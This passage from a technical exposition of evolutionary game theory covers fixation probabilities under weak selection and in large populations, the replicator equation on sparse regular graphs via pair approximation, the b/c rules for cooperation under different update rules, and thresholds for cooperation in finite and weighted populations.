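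In a coordination game with x* between one-third and two-thirds, selection opposes both A replacing B and B replacing A, though one replacement is still more likely than the other. With Skyrms's payoffs, stag hunters need a share above 75% to do better than hare hunters, so hare hunters need only a share above 25%. Under weak selection in a large population, a single hare hunter is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

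In small populations, the correction for games against oneself can also reverse which strategy is favored, as in Hilbe's example, where defection takes over in groups of fewer than ten. In one example from Nowak and colleagues, B always earns more than A in an infinite population, but only A is stable by their definition with up to 17 players. Both strategies are stable with 18 to 21 players, and only B is stable with 22 or more. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) describes eight patterns of selection between two strategies in finite populations, compared with three in infinite ones, and a single payoff table can produce several of them as N grows.

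### Which limit comes first

The one-third rule assumes weak selection and a large population, and the result depends on the order in which these two limits are taken. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, define both orders for the Moran process. If selection goes to zero first, the population size N is large and the selection strength w is far below 1/N. If the population goes to infinity first, w is small and N is far above 1/w.

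The simplest case is a mutant whose fitness advantage s doesn't depend on what the other players do. Its fixation probability is about 1/N + s/2 if selection goes to zero first and about s if the population goes to infinity first. With s = 0.001, the exact probability among 100 players is 0.0105, which matches the first expression. Among 100,000 players it is 0.0010, which matches the second, while the first gives about half that. The mutant is more likely to fix than a neutral one in both cases, but in a game that can differ between the two limits.

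| | Selection to zero first | Population to infinity first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation probability of one A-player | 1/N + w(R + 2S − T − 2P)/6 | w(S − P) if S > P and R + S > T + P; vanishes if S < P or R + S < T + P |
| A beats a neutral mutant if | R + 2S > T + 2P | S > P and R + S ≥ T + P |
| A's takeover is likelier than B's if | R + S > T + P | R + S > T + P |

(Sample and Allen also settle the remaining borderline cases, in which some of these quantities are equal.)

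The difference comes from the running totals L_i. When βL_i is tiny for every i, the terms e^(−βL_i) differ only slightly from 1, and a later lead can cancel an early deficit. In a very large population the totals grow with N, and a single stretch of negative totals makes some terms so large that the fixation probability goes to zero. To avoid this, A must be ahead on the running total at every point. The total has the sign of S − P just after the start and the sign of R + S − T − P at the end. Because A's lead is linear in x, the totals in between are positive if both of these are. The ratio ρ_B/ρ_A depends only on the last total, so the order of the limits cannot change which takeover is more likely.

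The games used so far give the following results for a single mutant in a large population.

| Mutant | Beats neutral, selection to zero first | Beats neutral, population to infinity first | Likelier than the reverse takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the donation game | No | No | No |
| Stag hunter among hare hunters | No | No | No |
| Hare hunter among stag hunters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat among defectors, ten rounds | Yes | No | Yes |
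| Contributor in the snowdrift game with 40% contributors at rest | Yes | No | No |
| Cooperator in the snowdrift game with b = 1, c = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the 40% snowdrift game, contributors spread easily at first, but the resting point is closer to universal free riding than to universal contribution, so a large population eventually ends up all free riders. Because this takes exponentially long, the fixation probability is a poor guide to what anyone would observe.

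Sample and Allen point out that infinitely many other limits lie between the two orders, with N growing and w shrinking together. The outcome depends roughly on the product of N and w. The next table shows what happens to one tit-for-tat player in the ten-round game at a fixed β of 0.001, with payoffs averaged over opponents.

| Players | Nβ | Fixation probability, as a multiple of 1/N |
|---|---|---|
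| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

With β and the payoffs held fixed, selection favours tit-for-tat up to somewhat below 100,000 players and opposes it beyond that. Nowak and colleagues found the same rise and fall for this game under the Moran process, and concluded that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. They also prove that, for fixed payoffs and any fixed w above zero, the fixation probability goes to zero as N grows whenever P > S. The payoffs must be fixed because, if R can be arbitrarily large, a single A-player only has to become two for the A-players' payoffs to carry them to fixation. Under weak selection, one A-player becomes two about half the time in a population of any size.

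### The replicator equation as one limit among several

The one-third rule cannot come from the replicator equation, which has no special point at x = 1/3. The rule applies when Nw is far below 1, where random drift outweighs selection. Traulsen and Hauert note that when Nw is far above 1, the equation's prediction holds again, and a rare strategy that earns less has practically no chance of fixation.

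The donation game with c = 0.5 per game, β = 0.001 and half the population cooperating shows how much these regimes differ. With 100 players, cooperators take over 49% of the time, so the equation is useless for predicting who wins. With 10,000 players they take over about 8% of the time, and with a million the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. All three populations are well mixed and have the same replicator equation.

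Benaïm and Weibull's error bound covers only a fixed period, and so does a result in *The frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2011) for populations that replace all their members at once. The replicator equation is therefore the limit of the complete graph when Nw goes to infinity and the period of rescaled time is also fixed.

According to Sample and Allen, the best-known fixation results for regular graphs appear to take selection to zero first, and it is unclear whether the opposite order is tractable for games on general graphs. Comparing those results with the replicator equation therefore changes both the network and the order of the limits. The fair baseline is the fixation probability on a complete graph under the same weak selection.

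## The same game on a sparse regular graph

When each player has only a few neighbours, copying surrounds players with others of their own strategy, and the share of cooperators no longer determines who meets whom. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the shares still follow a replicator equation, but with a different payoff table, if selection is weak, the population is infinite and every player has the same number of neighbours k, with k at least 3.

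### Counting pairs of neighbours

Their method, pair approximation, tracks the share x_i of each strategy i and the probability q_i|j that a neighbour of a j-player uses strategy i. With two strategies, the share x of cooperators and q_C|C, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, determine all the other shares and probabilities.

Pair approximation ignores all correlations beyond those between neighbours. For example, it assumes that if one neighbour of a cooperator is a defector, the cooperator's other neighbours are no more or less likely to be defectors. This is reasonable on an infinite tree, where a player's neighbours are connected only through that player, but less so on a graph with triangles, where they can also be neighbours of each other. Simulations therefore usually use random regular graphs, which have very few short loops when N is large.

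Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026) show in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* that the method's steady states depend only on the mean and variance of the number of neighbours using a given strategy. Their method can also include finer features of that distribution, such as its skewness.

### Neighbours become alike quickly

Suppose first that payoffs have no influence, so a random player simply copies a random neighbour. Consider the links between two cooperators. When a defector copies a cooperator, it gains a cooperator–cooperator link to the player it copied, and one to each cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours. That makes 1 + (k − 1)q_C|D new links on average. When a cooperator copies a defector, (k − 1)q_C|C such links disappear. The two events are equally frequent, so the number of these links stops changing when

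q_C|C − q_C|D = 1/(k − 1).

Among k − 1 neighbours, a cooperator therefore has on average one more cooperator than a defector has. Counting the mixed links from either end must give the same number, which fixes both values:

q_C|C = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1) and q_C|D = x − x/(k − 1).

Ohtsuki and colleagues, in *Evolutionary graph theory*, interpret this in terms of ancestry. With probability 1/(k − 1) a neighbour shares a common ancestor with the player, and otherwise it is like a random member of the population. In a population that is half cooperators, 67% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate at k = 4, 56% at k = 10 and 50.5% at k = 100. (At k = 2 the formula gives 100%. Each strategy then forms ever longer blocks on the ring, and the ring needs a separate calculation.)

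Clustering takes only a few generations to develop, whereas weak selection takes hundreds to change the shares. Place equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random on a graph with k = 4, and let them play the donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01 under death-birth updating. Half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate at the start. After three generations about 66% do, which is almost the final value, while the overall share of cooperators has fallen by only about 0.2 percentage points. (It falls until the clusters have mostly formed, and then rises by about 0.17 points per generation.)

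Ohtsuki and Nowak use this gap between the two time scales to recover an equation in the shares alone. They hold x fixed until the neighbourhoods settle, then insert the settled values of q into the equation for x. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, explain the gap by expanding both rates of change in powers of the selection strength. The rate for q has a term that doesn't depend on selection strength, while the leading term in the rate for x is proportional to it.

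Random copying therefore produces all the clustering, for defectors as much as for cooperators. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) points out that under weak selection the game has no effect on the clusters, although they do affect which strategy spreads.

### The replicator equation on graphs

Let a_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, and φ the average payoff in a well-mixed population with the same shares. Ohtsuki and Nowak's result is

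x_i' = x_i [Σ_j x_j(a_ij + b_ij) − φ].

The local-competition matrix b_ij depends on the update rule.

| Update rule | b_ij |
|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | (a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − a_jj)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)a_ii + a_ij − a_ji − (k + 1)a_jj]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)a_ii + 3a_ij − 3a_ji − (k + 3)a_jj]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

Pairwise comparison here means the Fermi rule, which gives exactly the same matrix as birth-death updating and differs only in speed.

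Each b_ij combines two payoff differences. The first, a_ii − a_jj, is how much more i-players earn against each other than j-players do, which matters because players with the same strategy cluster. The second, a_ij − a_ji, is how much more an i-player earns than a j-player when the two meet. Ohtsuki and Nowak call these effects assortativeness and spite. They have equal weight under birth-death updating. At k = 4, assortativeness has five times the weight of spite under death-birth updating and about 2.3 times under imitation.

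Since b_ij = −b_ji, one strategy's gain from local competition equals the other's loss, so the average payoff φ stays the same. With two strategies, the graph therefore changes only the payoffs between unlike players. R and P stay the same, S becomes S + h, and T becomes T − h, where h is b_ij for A against B.

All the entries b_ij go to zero as k grows, which leaves the ordinary replicator equation. The derivation does not cover the complete graph, because it assumes that the population is far larger than k, so the two cases agree only in the limit of many neighbours. Players add up their payoffs over k games, so w has to shrink as k grows for selection to stay weak.

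### The donation game and the b/c rules

In the donation game (R = b − c, S = −c, T = b, P = 0), death-birth updating gives

h = [(k + 1)(b − c) − c − b]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] = [kb − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The altered table adds h to the cooperator's well-mixed payoff advantage of −c, whichever strategy the other player uses. Putting −c over the same denominator, and using (k + 1)(k − 2) = k² − k − 2, gives

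−c + h = [kb − (k + 2)c − (k² − k − 2)c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] = k(b − ck)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The sign of the cooperators' advantage depends only on b − ck, so they spread from any mixed start if b/c > k and disappear if b/c < k. For imitation, the same steps give an advantage of k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)], so cooperators spread only if b/c > k + 2. Under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, the advantage is −kc/(k − 2), which is negative for any benefit. The figures below are for b = 5 and c = 1.

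| Neighbours k | Death-birth | Imitation | Birth-death and Fermi rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.29 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.42 | −1.67 |
| 10 | −0.57 | −0.67 | −1.25 |
| 100 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Limit of many neighbours | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the signs can be compared across the table, not the sizes, because Ohtsuki and Nowak drop a constant factor that depends on k and on the rule. With that factor restored, birth-death updating gives x' = −wkc x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1). At k = 3, defectors spread half as fast as they would if everyone played three random strangers and copied others at random, because clustering halves the number of encounters between unlike players.

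Sigmund's donation game, with b = 15 and c = 5, has a benefit-to-cost ratio b/c of exactly 3. In the first section's example, which used this game on a graph with k = 3, a cooperator had an advantage in one arrangement under death-birth updating. Averaged over all the arrangements that occur, neither strategy has an advantage, and with more than three neighbours defectors win.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived these rules in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* for the fixation probability of a single cooperator in a large population. In the donation game, the order of the two limits doesn't matter because the payoff advantage is the same at every share. The rules therefore hold whether Nw is large or small, as long as w is small and N is much larger than k. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the one-third rule also holds for other two-strategy games under death-birth updating.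 When the weak-selection limit is taken first, a single A-player is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant if A's share would grow at x = 1/3 in the replicator equation on graphs.

Ohtsuki and Nowak conjecture that the equation also works on many graphs with unequal numbers of neighbours if k is replaced by the average degree. *A simple rule* had found in simulations that the b/c rules roughly hold with the same substitution. The 2006 derivation doesn't cover these graphs, since it seems to require equal degrees and a locally tree-like graph, according to *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (2020).

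### Why clustering helps only under some rules

The b/c rules also follow from asking whose payoffs each update rule compares.

Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the same empty place. Take one cooperator and one defector among them. The cooperator pays ck in total and the defector pays nothing. Both had the same player in the place that is now empty, so that player contributes equally to both. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. The cooperator's lead is therefore

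b − ck.

Under the Fermi rule, the competitors are a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. The cooperator again pays ck and again has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours, which is worth b. But these two also play each other, and in that game the defector receives b while the cooperator receives nothing. The lead is

b − ck − b = −ck.

On a fixed graph, the benefit a cooperator gains from clustering exactly cancels the benefit it gives its rival. In the earlier calculation, where players competed with a random partner, there was no clustering, and the cooperator fell behind by c + b/k per game. Clustering adds b/k, so the cooperator falls behind by only c, as in the ordinary replicator equation.

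Imitation mixes the two kinds of comparison, because the updating player's own strategy competes with those of its k neighbours. Among all pairs of these k + 1 competitors with different strategies, a fraction k/(k + 2) consists of two neighbours, and the remaining 2/(k + 2) consists of the updating player and one neighbour. The average lead is

[k(b − ck) + 2(−ck)]/(k + 2) = k[b − (k + 2)c]/(k + 2),

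which is positive when b/c > k + 2.

Birth-death updating compares fitness across the whole population to pick who reproduces, but the offspring replaces a random neighbour. The number of cooperators changes only when that neighbour has a different strategy so, unlike the rules that compare individuals further apart, this one again depends on whether a cooperator is fitter than the defector beside it.

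Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that cooperation can benefit from the graph if the random step comes first and the payoff-dependent step second, regardless of whether birth or death comes first or which of them payoffs affect. If low payoffs make players more likely to die and a random neighbour then fills the empty site, cooperators do as badly as under birth-death updating.

### Games that a sparse graph leaves alone, and games that it changes

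In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a_ii = 0 and a_ij = −a_ji. Each b_ij is then a fixed multiple of a_ij, such as 2a_ij/(k − 2) under birth-death updating. The graph therefore multiplies all payoffs by the same positive number, which under weak selection changes only the speed of the dynamics. A rock-paper-scissors game in which a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts 1 has the same closed orbits on any regular graph, under any of the four update rules.

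In two-strategy games with an internal rest point, the graph shifts that point by h/(S − P + T − R). The table applies this formula to Sigmund's snowdrift game and Skyrms's stag hunt.

| Game and update rule | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 10 | Well mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, stable share of contributors: death-birth | 100% | 78% | 51% | 40% |
| Snowdrift: imitation | 80% | 64% | 49% | 40% |
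| Snowdrift: birth-death and Fermi rule | 20% | 30% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Stag hunt, share needed for stag to spread: death-birth | 69% | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| Stag hunt: imitation | 87.5% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Stag hunt: birth-death and Fermi rule | never spreads | 100% | 81% | 75% |

On the same graph, contributions can fall under one copying rule and become complete under another. Ohtsuki and Nowak prove that death-birth updating and imitation always raise the stable share of cooperators in the snowdrift game. Under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, the share rises only if b/c > 3/2, whatever the number of neighbours. Sigmund's game has b/c = 4/3, so the share falls under these two rules. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli reported from simulations with stronger selection that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and Nowak note that one of the update rules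 in those simulations was pairwise comparison.

In the stag hunt at k = 3, hare hunters can invade a population of stag hunters under birth-death updating, but not in a large well-mixed population. *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2008) gives an intuitive explanation. Random copying arranges rare invaders in small clusters, which can be pictured as a thin line of players running through the resident population. The invasion spreads if the tip of the line advances. A hare hunter at the tip earns 3 from each of its three games, for a total of 9. The stag hunter in front of it earns 4 from each of its two stag-hunting neighbours and nothing from the hare hunter, for a total of 8. The line therefore advances, because their meeting lowers the stag hunter's payoff but not the hare hunter's. Under death-birth updating, if that stag hunter dies, the hare hunter competes to replace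 it with stag hunters one step further away, who earn the full 12, and stag hunting resists the invasion.

The same mechanism can also protect a strategy. In one of their examples, A earns 1 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 2 against A and 0 against B. In a well-mixed population of A-players, a single B-player earns more than everyone else, so B spreads. On a graph with k = 3, each neighbour of a B-player earns 3 from it, while it earns only 2 from each of them, and A resists the invasion under birth-death, death-birth and imitation updating. A strategy can therefore be stable on a graph without being a Nash equilibrium. To test such predictions, they changed the strategy of 100 random players in a population of 10,000, with w = 0.01, and counted the invaders five generations later, averaging over 10,000 runs. The results agreed well with the formulas on random regular graphs with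 three to six neighbours.

When one strategy pays better but the other is risk dominant, the update rule also determines which one the graph favours. Ohtsuki and Nowak use a coordination game in which two A-players earn a each, two B-players earn 2 each, and when the two types meet A gets 0 and B gets 1. At a = 2.8, a population of all A earns more than one of all B, but B is risk dominant. In a well-mixed population, A spreads only if its share is above 53%. At k = 3 this threshold falls to 38% under death-birth updating and 45% under imitation, so A takes over from more than half of the possible starting shares. Under birth-death updating the threshold rises to 58%.

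A prisoner's dilemma outside the donation-game family can become a different type of game. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1, death-birth updating at k = 3 gives h = 2, and cooperators and defectors coexist in equal shares, as in a snowdrift game. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, h = 3 and cooperation spreads if the initial share of cooperators is above 5/7, as in a stag hunt. In a well-mixed population, defectors take over in both games from any mixed start.

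In rock-paper-scissors, the graph's effect depends on the payoff each strategy gets against itself. If all ties have the same payoff, as do all wins and all losses, a regular graph raises the payoff for a win by exactly as much as it lowers the payoff for a loss, so the population spirals inward or outward just as it does when well mixed. Ohtsuki and Nowak instead give the three strategies payoffs of 0, 4 and 2 against themselves. With these payoffs, a well-mixed population spirals outward, toward the loss of a strategy. At k = 3, the population still does so under birth-death updating, but it settles into a stable mixture of all three strategies under death-birth updating or imitation.

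### When partners and role models differ

So far, players have copied the same people they play with. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak let each player play with h partners and copy from g role models, with l people in both groups (h now being a number of partners). In *Evolutionary graph theory* they find that cooperators win the donation game if

b/c > hg/l under death-birth updating, and b/c > h(g + 2)/l under imitation.

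Under birth-death updating they never win.

The earlier comparison of payoffs explains the first condition, since among a cooperator's partners, only those who are also its role models are more likely than average to be cooperators. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the dead player was a partner of a given competitor with probability l/g, so each competitor has on average l − l/g other partners who are also role models. The probability that each of these is a cooperator is higher by 1/(g − 1) for the cooperator than for the defector. The cooperator therefore has l/g more cooperating partners on average, which adds bl/g to its payoff, while helping all its partners costs it ch.

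| Overlap, with 4 partners and 4 role models | b/c needed, death-birth | b/c needed, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 shared | 4 | 6 |
| 2 shared | 8 | 12 |
| 1 shared | 16 | 24 |
| None shared | Cooperators never win | Cooperators never win |

Cooperators do best when the two graphs coincide. Under death-birth updating, swapping the number of partners and the number of role models makes no difference. Under imitation, cooperators do better with fewer partners than role models. With 2 people in common, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 10.5 for 3 partners and 5 role models, but 12.5 for 5 partners and 3 role models.

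In *Breaking the symmetry*, Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth condition on random regular graphs with w = 0.1, using 15 million runs for each setting. In one setting, the formula gives a threshold of 7.5. The simulated threshold was about 8.7 with 100 players and 7.7 with 500, so the gap was smaller in the larger population.

In other games, the altered payoffs move gradually toward the ordinary ones as the overlap between partners and role models shrinks. In Sigmund's snowdrift game with four partners and four role models, death-birth updating gives a stable share of 78% contributors if all four role models are also partners, 55% if two are, 47% if one is, and the well-mixed 40% if none are.

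Simulations in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* suggest that cooperation does not always decline steadily as the two networks grow more different. Players could play with, or copy from, everyone within a chosen number of steps on an underlying network. They played a public goods game, in which a group shares the return on its members' contributions. When play was limited to direct neighbours and updating was by death-birth or imitation, cooperation fell at first as the copying network widened, then partly recovered or at least stopped falling as it widened further. The donation-game formula has no such reversal, since the required b/c rises in proportion to g if h and l stay fixed.

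### Games with more than two players

Many social dilemmas involve a whole group, and a group game's payoff need not be a sum of payoffs from pairs. In the public goods game, each cooperator contributes c, the pooled contributions are multiplied by r, and all members share the result equally, including those who contributed nothing. In a group of k + 1 players, each contributor gets back rc/(k + 1) from their own contribution, so in a well-mixed population contributing raises a player's payoff only if r > k + 1.

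On a graph, each player hosts one game with its k neighbours and joins the k games that its neighbours host. It therefore plays with its neighbours' neighbours too. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends pair approximation to this setting for any number of strategies, completing a series that began with two strategies and two players. Under the Fermi rule, the general equation is

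x_i' = (β/2) x_i [payoff of an i-player − average payoff of its neighbours],

with both payoffs averaged over the neighbourhoods that random copying produces. Under death-birth updating, the comparison is with players two steps away. This agrees with the two-player calculation, in which competitors for an empty place are also two steps apart.

For the public goods game with contributors and free riders, the Fermi rule gives the condition r > k + 1 on the graph as well, so the graph does not affect which strategy wins. Adding a third strategy changes this. Wang and colleagues add punishers, who contribute and also pay α for each free rider in the group to fine each one β. They set r = 3, c = 1, α = 0.7 and k = 4.

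In a well-mixed population, no fine is large enough to dislodge universal defection. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors loses 0.4 on the contribution and pays 2.8 to punish, while almost all defectors elsewhere go unpunished. On the graph, punishers cluster, and a defector next to one of them is likely to meet others. If the fine exceeds

β* = [(k + 1)/3][c + kα − rc/(k + 1)] − α,

which is about 4.6 here, defection disappears from any start that includes all three strategies, and contributors and punishers remain. A weak fine has the opposite effect. Below 0.9, defection wins from a larger range of starting points on the graph than in the well-mixed population.

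In a variant, punishers pay a fixed 0.7 into a common fund, and a defector pays one fine if its group includes at least one punisher. Plain contributors save the 0.7 and displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the contributors. In a well-mixed population the process ends there. On the graph, punishers can invade the defectors again if the fine exceeds 2.75, and the three strategies cycle. Wang and colleagues compared both cases with earlier simulations under much stronger selection (β = 2 in the Fermi rule, where β is not the fine) and found the same kinds of outcome, though at different values of the fine and the cost.

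Triangles limit how far these results apply. When two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, they belong to several of the same groups, and pair approximation does not account for this. For multiplayer games, it still appears to give the same answers as more exact methods under the Fermi rule, but under death-birth updating it agrees with them only on graphs without triangles. The exact thresholds for the public goods game include the clustering coefficient, which measures how common triangles are. Wang and colleagues note in their 2026 review that the thresholds obtained by pair approximation omit it.

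## How many neighbours make a population well mixed

The replicator equation on graphs assumes that a player's neighbours are a vanishingly small part of the population. On a complete graph, every other player is a neighbour. We can connect the two cases by keeping the population size N fixed and adding links until every player has N − 1 neighbours.

### The threshold in a finite population

In an infinite population under death-birth updating, cooperators win the donation game if b/c > k. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derive the exact condition for a finite population. They average payoffs per game and take the limit of weak selection at fixed N. On any connected regular graph, a single cooperator then takes over with probability

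ρ_C = 1/N + (w/2N)[b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)],

apart from terms of order w². The cooperator does better than a neutral mutant if the bracket is positive, and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore

(b/c)* = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

If N is much larger than k, this is close to k. Otherwise population size matters as much as the number of neighbours.

| Neighbours k | (b/c)*, 100 players | (b/c)*, 10,000 players |
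|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 196 | 40.3 |
| 50 | none | 50.5 |
| 99 | −99 | 101 |

The derivation follows strategies backwards in time. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, so a strategy's ancestry is a random walk on the graph. When the walks from two players meet, the players have a common ancestor. Let t_n be the average time until the walks meet if n random steps lead from one player to the other. The longer this takes, the more time the two players spend with different strategies. Under death-birth updating a cooperator's partners are one step away, its rivals two steps, and its rivals' partners three steps. Cooperation has the advantage if

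b(t_3 − t_1) > c t_2.

On every connected regular graph, t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3, which gives the formula above. The threshold is therefore the same for all such graphs with the same N and k, however their links are arranged. The condition in terms of t_1, t_2 and t_3 also holds for irregular graphs, and in simulations with 100 players it remained accurate when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%.

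### What a negative threshold means

On a complete graph, as calculated earlier, a cooperator earns c + b/(N − 1) less per game than a defector. No positive benefit can close this gap. The cooperator earns more only if b < −(N − 1)c, which means that it gives up payoff to harm its partners. In a population of 100, a player who gives up 1 per game has an advantage if it makes each partner lose more than 99. Biologists call such behaviour spite. It can be advantageous because a harmful player does not play against itself, so it faces one harmful player fewer than a player who does no harm.

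With fewer neighbours, clustering has the opposite effect. The two effects cancel at k = N/2, where the benefit drops out of the formula and only the cost remains. With more than N/2 neighbours, selection can favour costly harm but never costly help.

Allen and colleagues' condition for birth-death updating becomes −b > (N − 1)c on every regular graph, so the threshold is −(N − 1) whether players have three neighbours or N − 1. The death-birth threshold therefore differs greatly from this one on sparse graphs and equals it on a complete graph.

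A complete graph can support cooperation in a different game. Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026), in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, start from the same threshold of −(N − 1) and add random punishment of defectors. A punished defector loses a fraction of its payoff that rises with the share of cooperators among its neighbours. If punishment costs nothing, happens half the time and takes up to half the payoff, and players are risk-neutral, their formula gives a threshold of about +30 for 100 players on a complete graph.

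### One number for every two-strategy game

For games other than the donation game, Allen and colleagues use a general theorem about weak selection. On any graph, A's takeover is likelier than B's if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ, the structure coefficient, depends on the graph and the update rule but not on the payoffs. It measures how much the games between players with the same strategy count compared with games between players with different strategies. Since σ is the same in every game, the donation game is enough to determine it: σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1]. Substituting the threshold for regular graphs under death-birth updating gives

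σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N].

On a complete graph, k = N − 1 and σ reduces to (N − 2)/N, which is 0.98 for 100 players. If N goes to infinity with k fixed, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), which is 1.02 for 99 neighbours. As the number of neighbours grows, σ approaches 1 from below on the complete graph and from above on the large sparse graph. Setting σ = 1 gives the condition for a large well-mixed population, R + S > T + P.

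In the earlier coordination game, two A-players earn 2.8 each, two B-players earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair A gets 0 and B gets 1. A is more likely than B to take over if 2.8σ > 1 + 2σ, or σ > 1.25. In a very large population this requires fewer than nine neighbours. Among 100 players it requires fewer than eight, and with eight or more, selection favours the lower-payoff but risk-dominant B.

### Counting neighbours when some matter more

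Unequal link weights keep even a complete graph from being well mixed, and they also change the threshold. Allen and colleagues give every player one close partner, with a link of weight a, while all other links have weight 1. Each player still has N − 1 neighbours, but the formula for the threshold holds only if the Simpson degree replaces k. The Simpson degree is 1 divided by the probability that choosing a neighbour twice, independently and in proportion to link weight, gives the same one both times.

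| Weight of the link to the partner (100 players) | Share of play with the partner | Simpson degree | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 | −99 |
| 12 | 11% | 50 | none |
| 20 | 17% | 28 | 62 |
| 100 | 51% | 3.9 | 4.1 |

If each player spends half their time with one partner, the complete graph is about as favourable to cooperation as a regular graph with four neighbours. In general, cooperation can be favoured at some benefit only if the link to that partner has more than (√N + 2) times the weight of each other link, where N is the population size.

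Allen and colleagues computed thresholds for cooperation in networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. The networks were dense and behaved like well-mixed populations when they counted every recorded association, but could support cooperation when they gave full weight only to associations that were more frequent than expected by chance.

### How many are enough in a very large population

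The thresholds show which strategy selection favours, but not how closely the shares follow the well-mixed replicator equation over time. For that comparison, let N be practically infinite and keep k fixed. With payoffs averaged per game and the constant factor restored, the donation game gives

x' = w(b/k − c)[(k − 2)/(k − 1)] x(1 − x)

under death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating −c replaces b/k − c, and in a well-mixed population the factor (k − 2)/(k − 1) disappears as well. The table compares the speeds for b = 5 and c = 1.

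| Neighbours k | Cooperators, death-birth | Cooperators, birth-death |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | grow at 17% of the well-mixed speed of decline | decline at 67% of that speed |
| 5 | no change | 75% |
| 10 | decline at 44% | 89% |
| 30 | 80% | 97% |
| 100 | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The number of neighbours needed to make a population well mixed depends on the game and the update rule. When k is large, the relative error in speed is about (b/c + 1)/k under death-birth updating and 1/k under birth-death updating. To be within 5% of the well-mixed speed, a population needs about 21 neighbours per individual under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating it needs about 120 if b/c = 5 and about 1,000 if b/c = 50.

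These formulas rest on pair approximation. In *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Yu-Ting Chen proves that under death-birth updating, the strategy shares on many large graphs converge to a replicator equation with altered payoffs. The theorem allows any number of strategies. It typically requires 1/N ≪ w ≪ 1, so selection weakens as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/N. Selection is then strong enough to outweigh chance but weak enough for the neighbourhoods to settle before the shares change.

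The graph can be sparse, need not look like a tree, and can give players different numbers of neighbours. But Chen assumes that no player's share of the link weight is out of proportion to 1/N, and that lineages spread over the whole graph much faster than selection acts. The altered payoffs depend on three constants, which describe how often lineages that start a few steps apart avoid meeting early on. For the donation game on suitably uniform graphs, the constants reduce to the probability q that a two-step random walk returns to its start, and cooperators spread if bq > c. On a random regular graph q is 1/k, which gives the b/c > k rule again.

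This partly confirms Ohtsuki and Nowak's conjecture about graphs with unequal degrees. However, Chen's constants depend on the whole graph, and the proof does not show that the average degree can replace them.

On a square grid with wrapped edges, lineages spread so slowly that the theorem's conditions permit only very weak selection, and in the limit the equation contains no selection at all. The proof therefore leaves open whether the shares on a large grid follow some replicator equation.

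Chen also derives the size of the random fluctuations, which depends on how long the lineages of two random players take to meet. The average meeting time is N(k − 1)/[2(k − 2)] generations on a large random regular graph, compared with N/2 on a complete graph. With three neighbours it is N, so the variance due to chance is half as large as in a well-mixed population of the same size. With 10 neighbours it is 0.56N, and with 100 it is 0.505N.

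### When every player has many neighbours

Kitching and Galla extend pair approximation to networks with any distribution of degrees. In their network model, a player compares its current payoff with what it would earn against the same neighbours after switching. If only one role model is needed, as in the ordinary Fermi rule, a B-player switches to A at a rate that depends on the share of A-players among its neighbours, and the equation for x averages over all possible neighbourhoods.

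As the number of neighbours grows, these neighbourhoods become more alike. If half the population plays A and there is no clustering, the share of A among a player's neighbours has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 neighbours and 0.5 with 10,000. On an infinite complete graph, the share of A in every player's neighbourhood is exactly x, and the equation becomes the tanh equation of the Fermi rule.

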